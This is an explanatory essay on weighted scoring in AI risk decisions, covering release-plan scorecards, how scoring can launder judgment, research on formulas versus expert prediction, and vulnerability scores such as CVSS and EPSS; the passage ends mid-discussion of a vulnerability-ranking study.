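# Weighted scoring in AI risk decisions: when it improves judgment and when it disguises it

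## What weighted scoring is and where it enters AI risk decisions

Weighted scoring is a method for comparing options that differ in several respects. Assessors pick the considerations that matter, score every option on each, decide how much each should count, and add up the weighted scores. UK public bodies have used it to compare possible sites for a nuclear waste repository and to review services for exporters. People who assess AI risks also use it to decide how much scrutiny a system needs or to grade the companies that build the most capable models.

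People handle large amounts of complex information inconsistently. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), for years the principal UK government guidance on the subject, says the main purpose of techniques such as weighted scoring is to help with this problem. But the same arithmetic can also be used to launder judgment, which means presenting a discretionary choice, made on other grounds, as the result of a neutral procedure so that nobody has to defend it. Examining each part of the procedure helps to distinguish the two uses.

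### The parts of a weighted score

A criterion is one of the considerations on which assessors score the options, such as resistance to misuse. A score records how well an option does on one criterion, and a weight sets how much that criterion's score counts in the total. Multiply each score by its weight, add the products, and the result is the weighted sum:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is an option's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. In the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for UK civil servants, scores usually run from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 1, so the total is on the same scale as the scores.

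Suppose a developer must choose between three release plans for a model it has trained: full access for everyone at once, staged access that starts with a limited group of users, or delay. Its assessors score each plan from 0 to 10 (best) on four criteria.

| Release plan | Misuse safety (weight 0.3) | Reliability (0.2) | Security (0.2) | User benefit (0.3) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
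| Full access | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Staged access | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Delay | 9 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 |

For full access the sum is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9, or 6.5. Staged access wins with 6.7. Compared with full access, it scores three points higher on misuse safety and three points lower on user benefit, and these differences cancel because the two criteria carry the same weight. Reliability is the same for every plan, so the entire lead of 0.2 comes from one extra point on security. If a developer truthfully announced that staged access had scored highest, most people would conclude that safety had outweighed benefit, even though the two tied on these numbers.

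The weights work as exchange rates. Misuse safety and user benefit each have a weight of 0.3 and reliability has 0.2, so a point of misuse safety is worth one point of user benefit or 1.5 points of reliability. The size of a point depends on the scale, and changing the scale or the weights can change which option wins. The zero on each scale is also arbitrary, so the Government Analysis Function warns readers to compare differences between totals, never ratios. Readers can conclude that staged access (6.7) leads delay (6.0) by more than it leads full access, but not that it is 12 percent better than delay.

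Weighted scoring combines information mechanically, because anyone who puts the same scores and weights into the formula gets the same total. In holistic judgment, people instead combine the information in their heads without a fixed rule. Only the last step of weighted scoring is mechanical, since people still choose the criteria, award the scores and set the weights.

A weighted sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Full access has the lowest misuse safety score in the table and still comes close to winning. Assessors who find that unacceptable can add a gate, a minimum score on one criterion that an option must meet regardless of its total. A gate of 5 on misuse safety would remove full access and leave staged access the winner. A gate of 8 would leave only delay, which has the lowest total of the three, so the choice of gate may decide the result whatever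 the totals are.

Simple addition also assumes that the trade-off between two criteria stays the same whatever the score on a third. If a participant answers "it depends" when asked to trade one criterion off against another, this assumption may not hold, and the Government Analysis Function tells analysts to take that answer seriously. A release committee might well hear it, because safeguards on a company's own service do little good once somebody has stolen the model and runs it elsewhere. The value of a point of misuse safety therefore plausibly depends on the security score.

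Multicriteria analysis covers methods that compare options by scoring and weighting several criteria. UK usage has become confusing because HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, uses "multi-criteria analysis" to mean only crude weighting and scoring. The Treasury advises against this because it lacks an objective basis and can make decisions less transparent. It does permit "multi-criteria decision analysis" for cutting a long list of options to a short one. The approved version relies on swing weighting, in which people set weights by asking how much it matters to move each criterion from its worst to its best available level. Without that step, people can give a criterion a large weight just because it sounds important. In the release example, reliability has a fifth of the total weight but doesn't affect the ranking, because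 all three plans score 7 on it.

Analysts then do a sensitivity analysis, recomputing the result under other plausible weights, scores or scales to see whether the ranking holds. The UK guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives an example in which option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5, but a modest change of weights puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The example contains a slip, because C's score on one criterion is 40 when the scores first appear and 80 when the totals do, with no explanation. With the 40, C gets 68.5 under the old weights and 75 under the new ones, so A wins both times and the reversal depends on the changed score.

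### Predictive weights and value weights

Some weights are there to make a total forecast an outcome, and people can check the forecast against what happened. These are predictive weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a much-cited paper in psychology, combined students' test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how their professors would later rate them as graduate students. Once the ratings were in, he could compare one set of weights with another by seeing whose totals tracked them more closely. (Readers who go to the paper should know that psychologists writing on prediction use "criterion" for the outcome itself, where decision analysts use it for a consideration that goes into the total.)

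A value weight, such as the 0.3 on user benefit, represents how much of one good is worth giving up for another, and no outcome can verify it. Suppose the developer chooses staged access and a year passes without a serious incident. That is some evidence about whether the plan deserved its 7 for misuse safety, but not about how much benefit to users a given reduction in misuse is worth. Two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about that tradeoff.

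The distinction matters because most of the evidence in favour of formulas comes from prediction. Studies show that a simple rule can predict an outcome more accurately than an expert, but value weights don't predict an outcome. Someone who cites those studies to defend a release scorecard needs a further argument, perhaps that treating similar cases alike is valuable in itself. Dawes found that unit weights, meaning equal weights on criteria that have been put on a common scale, forecast well, but this doesn't show that misuse safety and user benefit matter equally.

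Some cases fall in between. Dawes considered a university that wants to admit students who will flourish in their profession over the long run, an outcome nobody had defined well and nobody could observe until at least twenty years after the doctorate. He still favoured combining the predictors by formula, because people have a rough idea whether each one counts for or against an applicant. Much of AI risk is similar. Catastrophic misuse of a model would be observable, but it is rare or has never happened, so weights meant to predict it may go unchecked for a long time. They are still predictive weights, because evidence could correct them if it arrived. One table can also contain both kinds of weight. Assessors may use predictive weights to forecast misuse from test results, then put a value weight on that misuse score when they add it to the total.

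These problems also apply to swing weighting. It gives people a better question to answer, but their answers are still preferences, so the Treasury claims too much when it describes the method as a way to "objectively weigh" expert and stakeholder opinion. The Department for Communities and Local Government was more candid in its manual, which told analysts to address openly whose objectives the scores and weights represent. For a release plan, these could include the objectives of the developer, its customers, and the people who would suffer from misuse, and there is no reason to expect all of them to give the same numbers.

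### Where AI practice uses scores

Intake questionnaires are the clearest example. Canadian federal departments that want to automate an administrative decision must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 mitigation questions up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring heavier obligations, such as stricter peer review and more human involvement. Mitigation lowers the risk score by 15 percent if the system earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, and otherwise has no effect. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays at Level III, but with 62 its score drops to 45 percent, which is Level II.

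A US example is the Responsible AI Lab's *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits*, which has 60 scoreable questions for organisations that use AI in housing, lending or insurance and produces a profile of both benefits and risks. Before designing it, the Lab reviewed several existing assessments, including Canada's, and criticised their recurring reliance on self-reported information and limited attention to outcomes after deployment. Unless someone tracks those outcomes, it is impossible to check whether the points on a risk question predict anything.

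Security teams rank software flaws by severity scores computed from a set of ratings. Outside groups also rate AI developers. For example, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The policies that Stelling and colleagues scored mostly rely instead on capability thresholds. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, are published by developers to explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers apply these thresholds one risk at a time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the frameworks often omit the step from separate risks to an overall verdict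 or leave it implicit. They mention a weighted sum as one way to take that step, and they leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, that is, whether every risk should have its own gate.

One argument for scoring is that nearly any decision between options with different strengths implies weights, even without numbers, and people who never write theirs down have no way to notice when they change from one release to the next. However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across different domains of harm. That objection would apply strongly to a total that adds the risk of a biological attack to the risk of discrimination.

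### Three questions that expose laundered judgment

Every scorecard contains judgment, so the accusation that one disguises it is easy to make and nearly impossible to answer. People can instead check whether the procedure constrained anyone by asking whether it could have produced an unwelcome answer, whether the assessors fixed the weights before they knew the options, and whether an outsider can see a departure from the result. A scorecard can pass these checks and still rest on bad weights, and a choice that fails them may be a wise one that its makers ought to defend in their own words.

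Weighted scoring can produce an unwelcome answer only if that answer is among the options scored. The Treasury asks for a shortlist of around five, including business as usual, so that decision makers have genuine choices. A developer that scores only full access against staged access cannot learn from the scores that it should wait. The group's response to a surprising total also matters. The UK options-appraisal guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, includes a "sense check" that the ranking fits what the group expected, given the scores they awarded. This check catches typing errors and misread scales, but it can also lead the group to adjust the inputs until its favourite leads. A group that examines unwelcome results harder than welcome ones is probably doing the latter. Canada's questionnaire requires departments that do not know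 an answer to select the lowest-scoring option, which on the risk questions biases the result towards a lower level and lighter obligations.

Buyers in public tenders ordinarily fix the weights before the bids come in. In the release table, each of the three plans comes first under some set of weights, so a committee that has already seen the scores can pick its winner by picking its weights. But an honest team may also set its weights after seeing the options, because some methods require it. In the lighter form of multicriteria analysis, assessors give 0 to the worst option on a criterion and 100 to the best, and the swing weights depend on that range, so neither scores nor weights can be set until the options are known. A team can avoid this by defining the ends of each scale in advance, which the Government Analysis Function treats as the more rigorous method. A developer could write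 down what 0 and 10 on misuse safety mean, set its weights over those ranges, and keep them for its next several models.

An override is a decision that departs from what the scoring procedure recommends, and it is not misconduct. The Department for Communities and Local Government treated the final choice as a separate stage because no technique can take in every relevant judgment, such as judgments about political impact. Outsiders need the rule, the result and the decision to be public. Canadian departments must publish the final results of their assessments, and the government lists the obligations for each level, so a reader can at least compare what a department must do with what it does, although the department itself supplies the answers that determine its level. Developers' frameworks give outsiders less information. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in them so vague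 that it is difficult to predict a company's decisions or to determine whether it has kept its word. If the developer in the example announced that it had considered misuse, reliability, security and user benefit and had chosen full access, nobody outside the company would know that its own table had ranked staged access first.

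## Why simple formulas often beat expert judgment at prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about how best to forecast what people will do, such as whether an applicant will succeed in law school or a prisoner will reoffend on parole. He compared experts with fixed rules, giving both the same information about each person and a question with only a few possible answers. The expert judges the information as a whole and the rule combines it with a formula, so any difference in accuracy comes from how they combine it. In Meehl's review, which covered 20 studies by Kaufmann and Wittmann's count in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), the rules were seldom worse than the experts and often better.

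The earliest of these studies used a very crude rule. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s, chose 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age and whether he had held a job, and added one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Their predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, and their predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 percent of the time. With a cut-off at ten points, the score was right 86 and 51 percent of the time, about as good as the better psychiatrist on each kind of forecast. It also gave a forecast for every man, while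 the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

Critics of this approach held that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 percent chance of doing so, because the pattern of his own life determines whether he will. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to similar complaints from doctors that a doctor who picks a treatment because it worked before is also generalising from past patients, sometimes from only two or three. Meehl agreed that cases are unique, but he thought people should still count how often each method predicts them correctly.

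Grove and colleagues did that count on a larger scale in 2000, with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Recht reports that formulas did substantially better in 46 percent of the studies, experts did substantially better in just under 6 percent, and 48 percent were near ties. Other ways of running the analysis put the formulas' share as low as 33 percent and the experts' share as high as 16 percent.

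Later reviews found similar results. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that statistical methods had a 13 percent advantage over mental health practitioners in their most stringent sample of 48 comparisons. Statistics did better in 52 percent of these comparisons, clinicians did better in 10 percent, and 38 percent were ties. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from hiring and university admissions. Accuracy was measured as a correlation, where 0 means forecasts are unrelated to outcomes and 1 means they are perfectly related. For job performance, formulas reached 0.44 and holistic judgment 0.28, although the experts often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. For students' grades, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48.

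The gap almost vanished for other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree (0.47 against 0.46). The holistic figure comes from only 161 students and depends heavily on one study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54. The formulas' lead also disappeared for two of the outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for weights that fit one sample too closely.

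### Why a copy of the expert can beat the expert

Goldberg (1970) found that wrongly weighting the information can't fully explain why experts lose to formulas. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to read 861 psychiatric patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and judge whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. He then fitted a formula to each psychologist's answers, without using the true diagnoses, to reproduce the weights that psychologist had given the scores. Psychologists call this technique bootstrapping. According to Dawes, 26 of the 29 formulas predicted the actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied.

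A copy of this kind has no knowledge that the original lacks. Its advantage is that it uses the same weights every time, while a person's weights shift from case to case under irrelevant influences. The lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, makes it possible to calculate what this costs. It describes a judge as looking at an outcome through a set of predictors, the pieces of information that go into the forecast. To a first approximation, the correlation between judgments and outcomes is a product of three numbers:

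accuracy ≈ Rₑ × G × Rₛ

Rₑ is how predictable the outcome is, measured by the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the predictors. G is how closely the judge's weighting policy matches the best one. Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows their own policy.

Suppose the outcome has a predictability of 0.7, the judge's policy matches the best one at 0.85, and the judge's consistency is 0.75. The judge's accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 0.45. A formula that copies the judge's policy has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.60. Replacing the judge's weights with the best ones would raise accuracy to 0.7, a smaller gain than the one from consistency.

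The approximation leaves out something that defenders of expertise care about. A judge who departs from the usual weights may have noticed a pattern that a weighted sum can't express. The full lens model equation adds a term for this:

accuracy = Rₑ × G × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

C is the correlation between the part of the judgments that the judge's policy doesn't explain and the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum doesn't explain. If the judge's departures from the policy are random, C is 0. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08 from earlier research. With that value, the judge's accuracy in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.48, still well below the copy's 0.60. To match the copy, the judge would need a C of about 0.31, roughly four times the average.

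The gap in the example is larger than in most real tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann gathered 35 lens model studies and found that copies beat judges on average, and by more when the outcome was objective. They found no clear evidence that the gain depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts. Most of the gains they list are below 0.1, such as 0.07 for physicians assessing heart disease and 0.03 for loan officers predicting bankruptcy. Sometimes the judges did better, as when clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests beat their copies by 0.14 or more.

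Copying also doesn't help if the expert's policy is bad. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists coded features of biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients survived. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from copying these pathologists at -0.01, so making their policy consistent achieved nothing. But Dawes reports that the features they coded did predict survival when a statistical model set the weights, so the pathologists could see what mattered on a slide and went wrong only in combining it into one rating.

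### Why the exact weights matter so little

If copies of the judges beat the judges because they are consistent, other consistent weights might do just as well. Dawes and Corrigan tested this in 1974. They put the predictors on a common scale, gave each one the right sign (so that it raised or lowered the prediction as it should), and chose the sizes of the weights at random. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of several data sets. Dawes later compared the formulas' average correlation with the outcome to the correlations for the judges, copies of the judges, unit weights, and weights fitted to outcomes and then tested on new cases.

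| What was forecast | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

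Random weights did about as well as the copies or better, so the experts' particular weights added little beyond the right signs. Unit weights beat both in every row. The table is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two rows on grades cover the same 90 students and the committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 people. However, the pattern also held for individual judges. None of the Illinois judges beat unit weights at predicting grades, and only five of the 29 psychologists beat them at diagnosis.

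Fitted weights clearly beat unit weights only in the psychiatric data, as one would expect from the number of cases. Fitting weights to outcomes picks up chance patterns in the sample along with real relationships, and Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than unit weights on new cases. The psychiatric data had 861 patients for 11 predictors, or about 78 per predictor, while the grades data had 90 students for ten predictors, or nine per predictor. A team with ten predictors and no more than a few dozen known outcomes would probably do better to weight the predictors equally than to estimate the weights.

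A short calculation shows why large differences in weights can leave a forecast nearly unchanged. Take two predictors, X and Y, on a common scale. One formula gives Y twice the weight of X, the other gives X twice the weight of Y, so the two could hardly disagree more about which predictor matters. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the correlation between the formulas' totals is:

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

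With r = 0 this is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. With r = 0.5 it rises to 0.93, because people who score high on one predictor tend to score high on the other, and both formulas then put them near the top. But with r = -0.5 it falls to 0.50, and with r = -0.8 the two totals are uncorrelated. So the finding that weights hardly matter applies to predictors that are unrelated or rise together, such as test scores and grades. It fails when one criterion tends to fall as the other rises, as sometimes happens with safety and usefulness.

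Unit weights also benefit from averaging. Each predictor contains some information and some noise, and the noise partly cancels when the predictors are added together. If three predictors each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with each other, their plain sum correlates at 0.44 with the outcome.

Measures must be put on a common scale before they are weighted equally, and Dawes called equal weighting without this step nonsensical. Among serious applicants to graduate school in his time, test scores ran from about 500 to 800 and grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0, so adding the raw numbers would in effect rank applicants by test score alone.

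Adding up variables can predict well even when the true relationship involves multiplication. In a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters calculated the true values by multiplying these properties in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three properties still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, while people's estimates had a correlation of 0.84. The sum worked because more of any property always meant a higher value, whatever the other two were. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that when this holds, people mainly need to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add."

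### Where doctors hold their own

Medical diagnosis is the most serious counterexample. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) examined 31 studies that compared doctors with statistical rules on the same patients, for conditions such as blood clots and broken ankles. It looked at how many patients each method cleared of the condition, and what share of the cleared patients really had it. In the 46 comparisons, the rule never cleared more patients while also missing fewer diagnoses. The two methods missed similar shares of diagnoses in 36 comparisons, and the rule missed more in eight. The rule missed fewer in only two, and in both it also raised more false alarms.

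The review's conclusion that rules are "rarely superior" is fair, but it counts a rule as superior only if it both misses fewer diagnoses and raises fewer false alarms. A rule that raises fewer false alarms without missing more diagnoses is also an improvement. Excluding five comparisons in which the doctors could see the rule's result, the rule did better by this looser standard in seven of the remaining 41, and the doctors did better in 14. The two tied on both measures in another 16, and each was better on one measure in the other four. Doctors therefore did better than rules by this standard too, which casts doubt on the idea that formulas win everywhere.

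A rule's designers may deliberately set its cut-off low so that it misses almost nobody, while each doctor uses their own implicit cut-off. Sanders and colleagues think that many of the apparent differences in accuracy between rules and doctors come from these cut-offs. If so, choosing between a rule and a doctor depends on how much weight to give a missed diagnosis compared with a false alarm, which is a value judgment.

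In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors recorded their findings on a structured form, which may have made their judgments more accurate. A form that makes doctors check the same signs in every patient plausibly gives them some of the consistency behind formulas' advantage. Scoring the criteria one by one may therefore improve a person's judgment even if nobody uses the total.

The studies were of poor quality, and 27 of the 31 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The most common problem probably favoured the rules, because researchers often applied a rule afterwards and may have known who had the disease. In the studies of ankles and sore throats, the bias may have favoured the doctors. They probably knew that most patients would get an X-ray or a throat swab anyway, so they could risk calling more of them healthy. In a randomised trial of the ankle rules, where the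 decisions had consequences, emergency doctors ordered X-rays for 99.6 percent of patients, while the rules called for them in 79 percent.

### Broken legs and what overrides do to accuracy

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting an expert overrule a formula. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table, and no table covers every such accident.

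Meehl accepted that experts can notice things a table leaves out, but argued that people can keep a record of these exceptions too. When a clinician says that a case is different, someone should check how often the clinician has been right about such exceptions before. If that record is worse than the table's, the clinician should defer to the table.

When an expert reverses some of a rule's yes-or-no forecasts, accuracy improves only if the rule was wrong in more than half of those cases. This is harder to achieve than it seems. Suppose a rule gets 800 of 1,000 forecasts right and an expert reverses 100 of them. If the expert picks cases no better than chance, the reversals correct about 20 errors and introduce about 80, so the number of correct forecasts falls to about 740. A broken leg easily justifies a reversal, but a feeling that an applicant is unusually promising probably doesn't.

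Recht argues that formulas win such contests almost by definition, because everyone has agreed to judge forecasts by their average score. Suppose 30 of 100 parolees with identical records reoffend, and each forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). A forecaster who gives every parolee a 30 percent chance has an average penalty of 0.21. Another, who gives half of them 10 percent and the rest 50 percent but can't tell who is more likely to reoffend, averages 0.25. If the two groups do reoffend at those rates, the second forecaster's average drops to 0.17. Treating similar cases differently therefore reduces accuracy unless the forecaster has information that separates them.

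Recht's mathematical argument is about the best possible rule for a given set of data, but people have to estimate that rule from past cases, and a badly built rule can lose to a good expert. The argument also doesn't cover experts who have information the rule lacks, as in the broken leg example.

There is little direct evidence on overrides. The low average for C suggests that experts seldom gain much by departing from their usual weights, although those studies measured judges working without a formula. The review by Sanders and colleagues includes five comparisons between a rule alone and doctors who had the rule's result and could overrule it. The rule alone did better in two of them because it cleared more patients without missing a larger share of diagnoses. The doctors did better in two others because the rule alone missed more diagnoses, and the fifth comparison was a tie.

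One of the two studies that favoured the rule covered 1,974 patients with possible neck injuries. The rule on its own would have cleared 43 percent of them, while doctors using the rule cleared 38 percent. Neither missed any of the 12 patients who were injured. The doctors' caution left about 100 more patients uncleared and found no additional injuries, but 12 injuries are too few to show that the caution was useless.

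A formula's mistakes are also easier to see than its advantage. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he and Goldberg knew of no clinician who had done better. Staff who override a formula whenever it looks wrong will remember the errors they caught, but they will need a written record to see the correct forecasts they replaced with wrong ones.

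Some arguments for discretion don't depend on accuracy. Recht points out that a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the evaluation doesn't measure, and that the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. He also warns that people who routinely defer to formulas can lose the expertise needed to notice an unusual fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. These arguments support keeping people involved even when they forecast less well, but anyone who makes them should say so and not claim better predictions.

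### The conditions the result needs

People have to choose a formula's predictors, which requires knowing which facts bear on the outcome and in which direction. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. Unit weights on irrelevant questions produce a consistent score that doesn't predict the outcome. Each predictor's direction also has to stay the same whatever the values of the others. If a fact is a sign of danger in one kind of case but reassuring in another, a plain sum will mislead.

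The outcome must also be defined. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Without an agreed outcome, nobody can say whether the formula or the expert did better. Dawes nevertheless applied the approach to a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so researchers suggested equal ones, and the city adopted a bullet that was better on all three counts than the one in use. The case is a good argument for separating technical ratings from policy, but it doesn't show that the weights were right. The weights expressed a value judgment that the parties could accept. Dawes also notes that only eight bullets were not outdone by another, and any set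 of weights would have picked one of those eight.

Predictive weights also need feedback, meaning records of what happened after each forecast. Without such records, people can still use unit weights or weights from earlier research, but they can't check whether the total predicts anything in their own setting. AI assessments differ greatly in whether such records ever become available. Feedback may also improve expert judgment by making experts more consistent or giving them better weights. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies in which judges learned how accurate they had been, reasoning that managers and physicians seldom find out in practice, so their results provide little evidence about experts who get prompt and reliable feedback.

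Finally, for a formula to predict well, the future has to resemble the past. Recht reports that statistical rules can quickly lose accuracy as populations change. For this reason, technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Kuncel and colleagues, however, found no evidence that changes in jobs make hiring formulas useless. They point out that a weighted sum still predicts well when the ideal weights shift, as long as no predictor starts to count in the opposite direction.

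Both can be right because they concern different kinds of change. A formula can stay accurate when the importance of each predictor changes moderately, but not when predictors stop predicting or when the outcome has new causes that none of them pick up. An expert who hears about a new cause early may then predict better for a while, and the people running the formula will learn of this only if they keep comparing its forecasts with results.

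## Scoring AI systems and vulnerabilities, with and without outcomes to check

People can check a formula's forecasts only where someone records the outcomes. Among the scores used for AI risk, those for software vulnerabilities come closest to meeting this condition. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a system or disrupt it, and AI products have them like any other software. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports about 25,000 newly published vulnerabilities in 2022. The typical company fixes about 15 percent of its open vulnerabilities in a month, so security teams have to choose which to fix first. Sensors on networks around the world later record which vulnerabilities attackers tried to use. Questionnaires about AI systems seldom come with such a record, and catastrophes are too rare to provide one.

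### A score copied from experts and a score fitted to attacks

The standard score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3, an assessor answers eight questions about a vulnerability. Four concern the difficulty of the attack: whether it works over a network (AV), whether it needs unusual conditions (AC), whether the attacker needs an account with special privileges (PR), and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file (UI). Three concern the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The eighth is whether the attack can spread beyond the flawed component. Every answer has a fixed number, and if the attack can't spread, the formulas that Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) set out in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* come down to this:

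exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal, with a maximum of 10

A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, with no account and no help from the victim, gets the four numbers 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability score of 3.9. If all three kinds of damage are severe, each counts 0.56, which makes the impact score 5.9 and the total 9.8. If the victim has to click on something, the last of the four numbers drops to 0.62 and the total to 8.8.

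These numbers come from expert opinion. The specialists who maintain CVSS sorted real vulnerabilities into five levels of severity, gave each level a range of scores, and built an equation that put most vulnerabilities in the right range. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) checked the equation for the US standards institute NIST in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. Twelve of the specialists compared the 66 most common combinations of answers, which cover 90 percent of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. The CVSS scores were on average 0.13 points, and never more than 0.40 points, away from the nearest set of scores that agreed with the specialists' combined judgments.

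CVSS is therefore a formula that closely reproduces its experts' judgments, like Goldberg's models of the psychologists. Mell and colleagues conclude that the security community can use the equation without understanding how it works. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to know what these experts consider severe, but the scores don't show whether attackers target the same vulnerabilities.

CVSS version 4 replaced the equation with a lookup table but still relies on expert judgment. According to CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), a copy of the official guide, the designers grouped 15 million combinations of answers into 270 sets and had experts rank the sets. The guide also warns that the base score measures severity, not risk.

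The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes from the same association of security teams, but it estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. For its third version, Jacobs and colleagues gathered 6.4 million records of attempted attacks on 12,243 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities published by the end of 2022. They described each vulnerability by 1,477 facts, such as its vendor, its age, how it was rated on each CVSS question and whether anyone had published working attack code. They used machine learning on a year of records, up to October 2022, to find which combinations of facts preceded attacks, then tested the resulting forecasts on the attacks of December 2022.

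The program combines 65 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the vulnerability, into one forecast, so EPSS is no longer a weighted sum. The first version was close to one, combining 16 facts in a formula that fits in a spreadsheet. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, CVSS scored 0.05 in the December test, the first version of EPSS 0.30, the second 0.43 and the third 0.78. The first version scored higher than CVSS even though its designers had built it to forecast a vulnerability's first year, not the next 30 days. But the later versions did much better, which limits the earlier finding that exact weights hardly matter. EPSS had about 130 vulnerabilities for each input, far more than the 15 or 20 that Dawes recommended before fitting weights to outcomes.

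EPSS's probabilities were also close to the observed rates. About 4 percent of vulnerabilities came under attack that month. Giving every vulnerability a 4 percent chance would have produced an average squared error of about 0.04, compared with 0.016 for EPSS.

### What the comparisons found

Many companies fix every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more. In December 2022, this policy would have caught 82 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers tried to use, but it would have required fixing 58 percent of all published vulnerabilities. With EPSS, a team could have caught the same share by fixing 7 percent. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports a similar gap on newer data, with 51 percent to fix using CVSS and 6 percent using EPSS.

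People who develop EPSS ran these tests, and they counted anything their partners' sensors detected as an attack, the same kind of data they used to train the model. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used a different outcome, whether a vulnerability was added to a US government list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. They reconstructed each vulnerability's scores as of 30 days after publication, selected the top 5 percent under each system, and counted how many were added to the list in the next 180 days.

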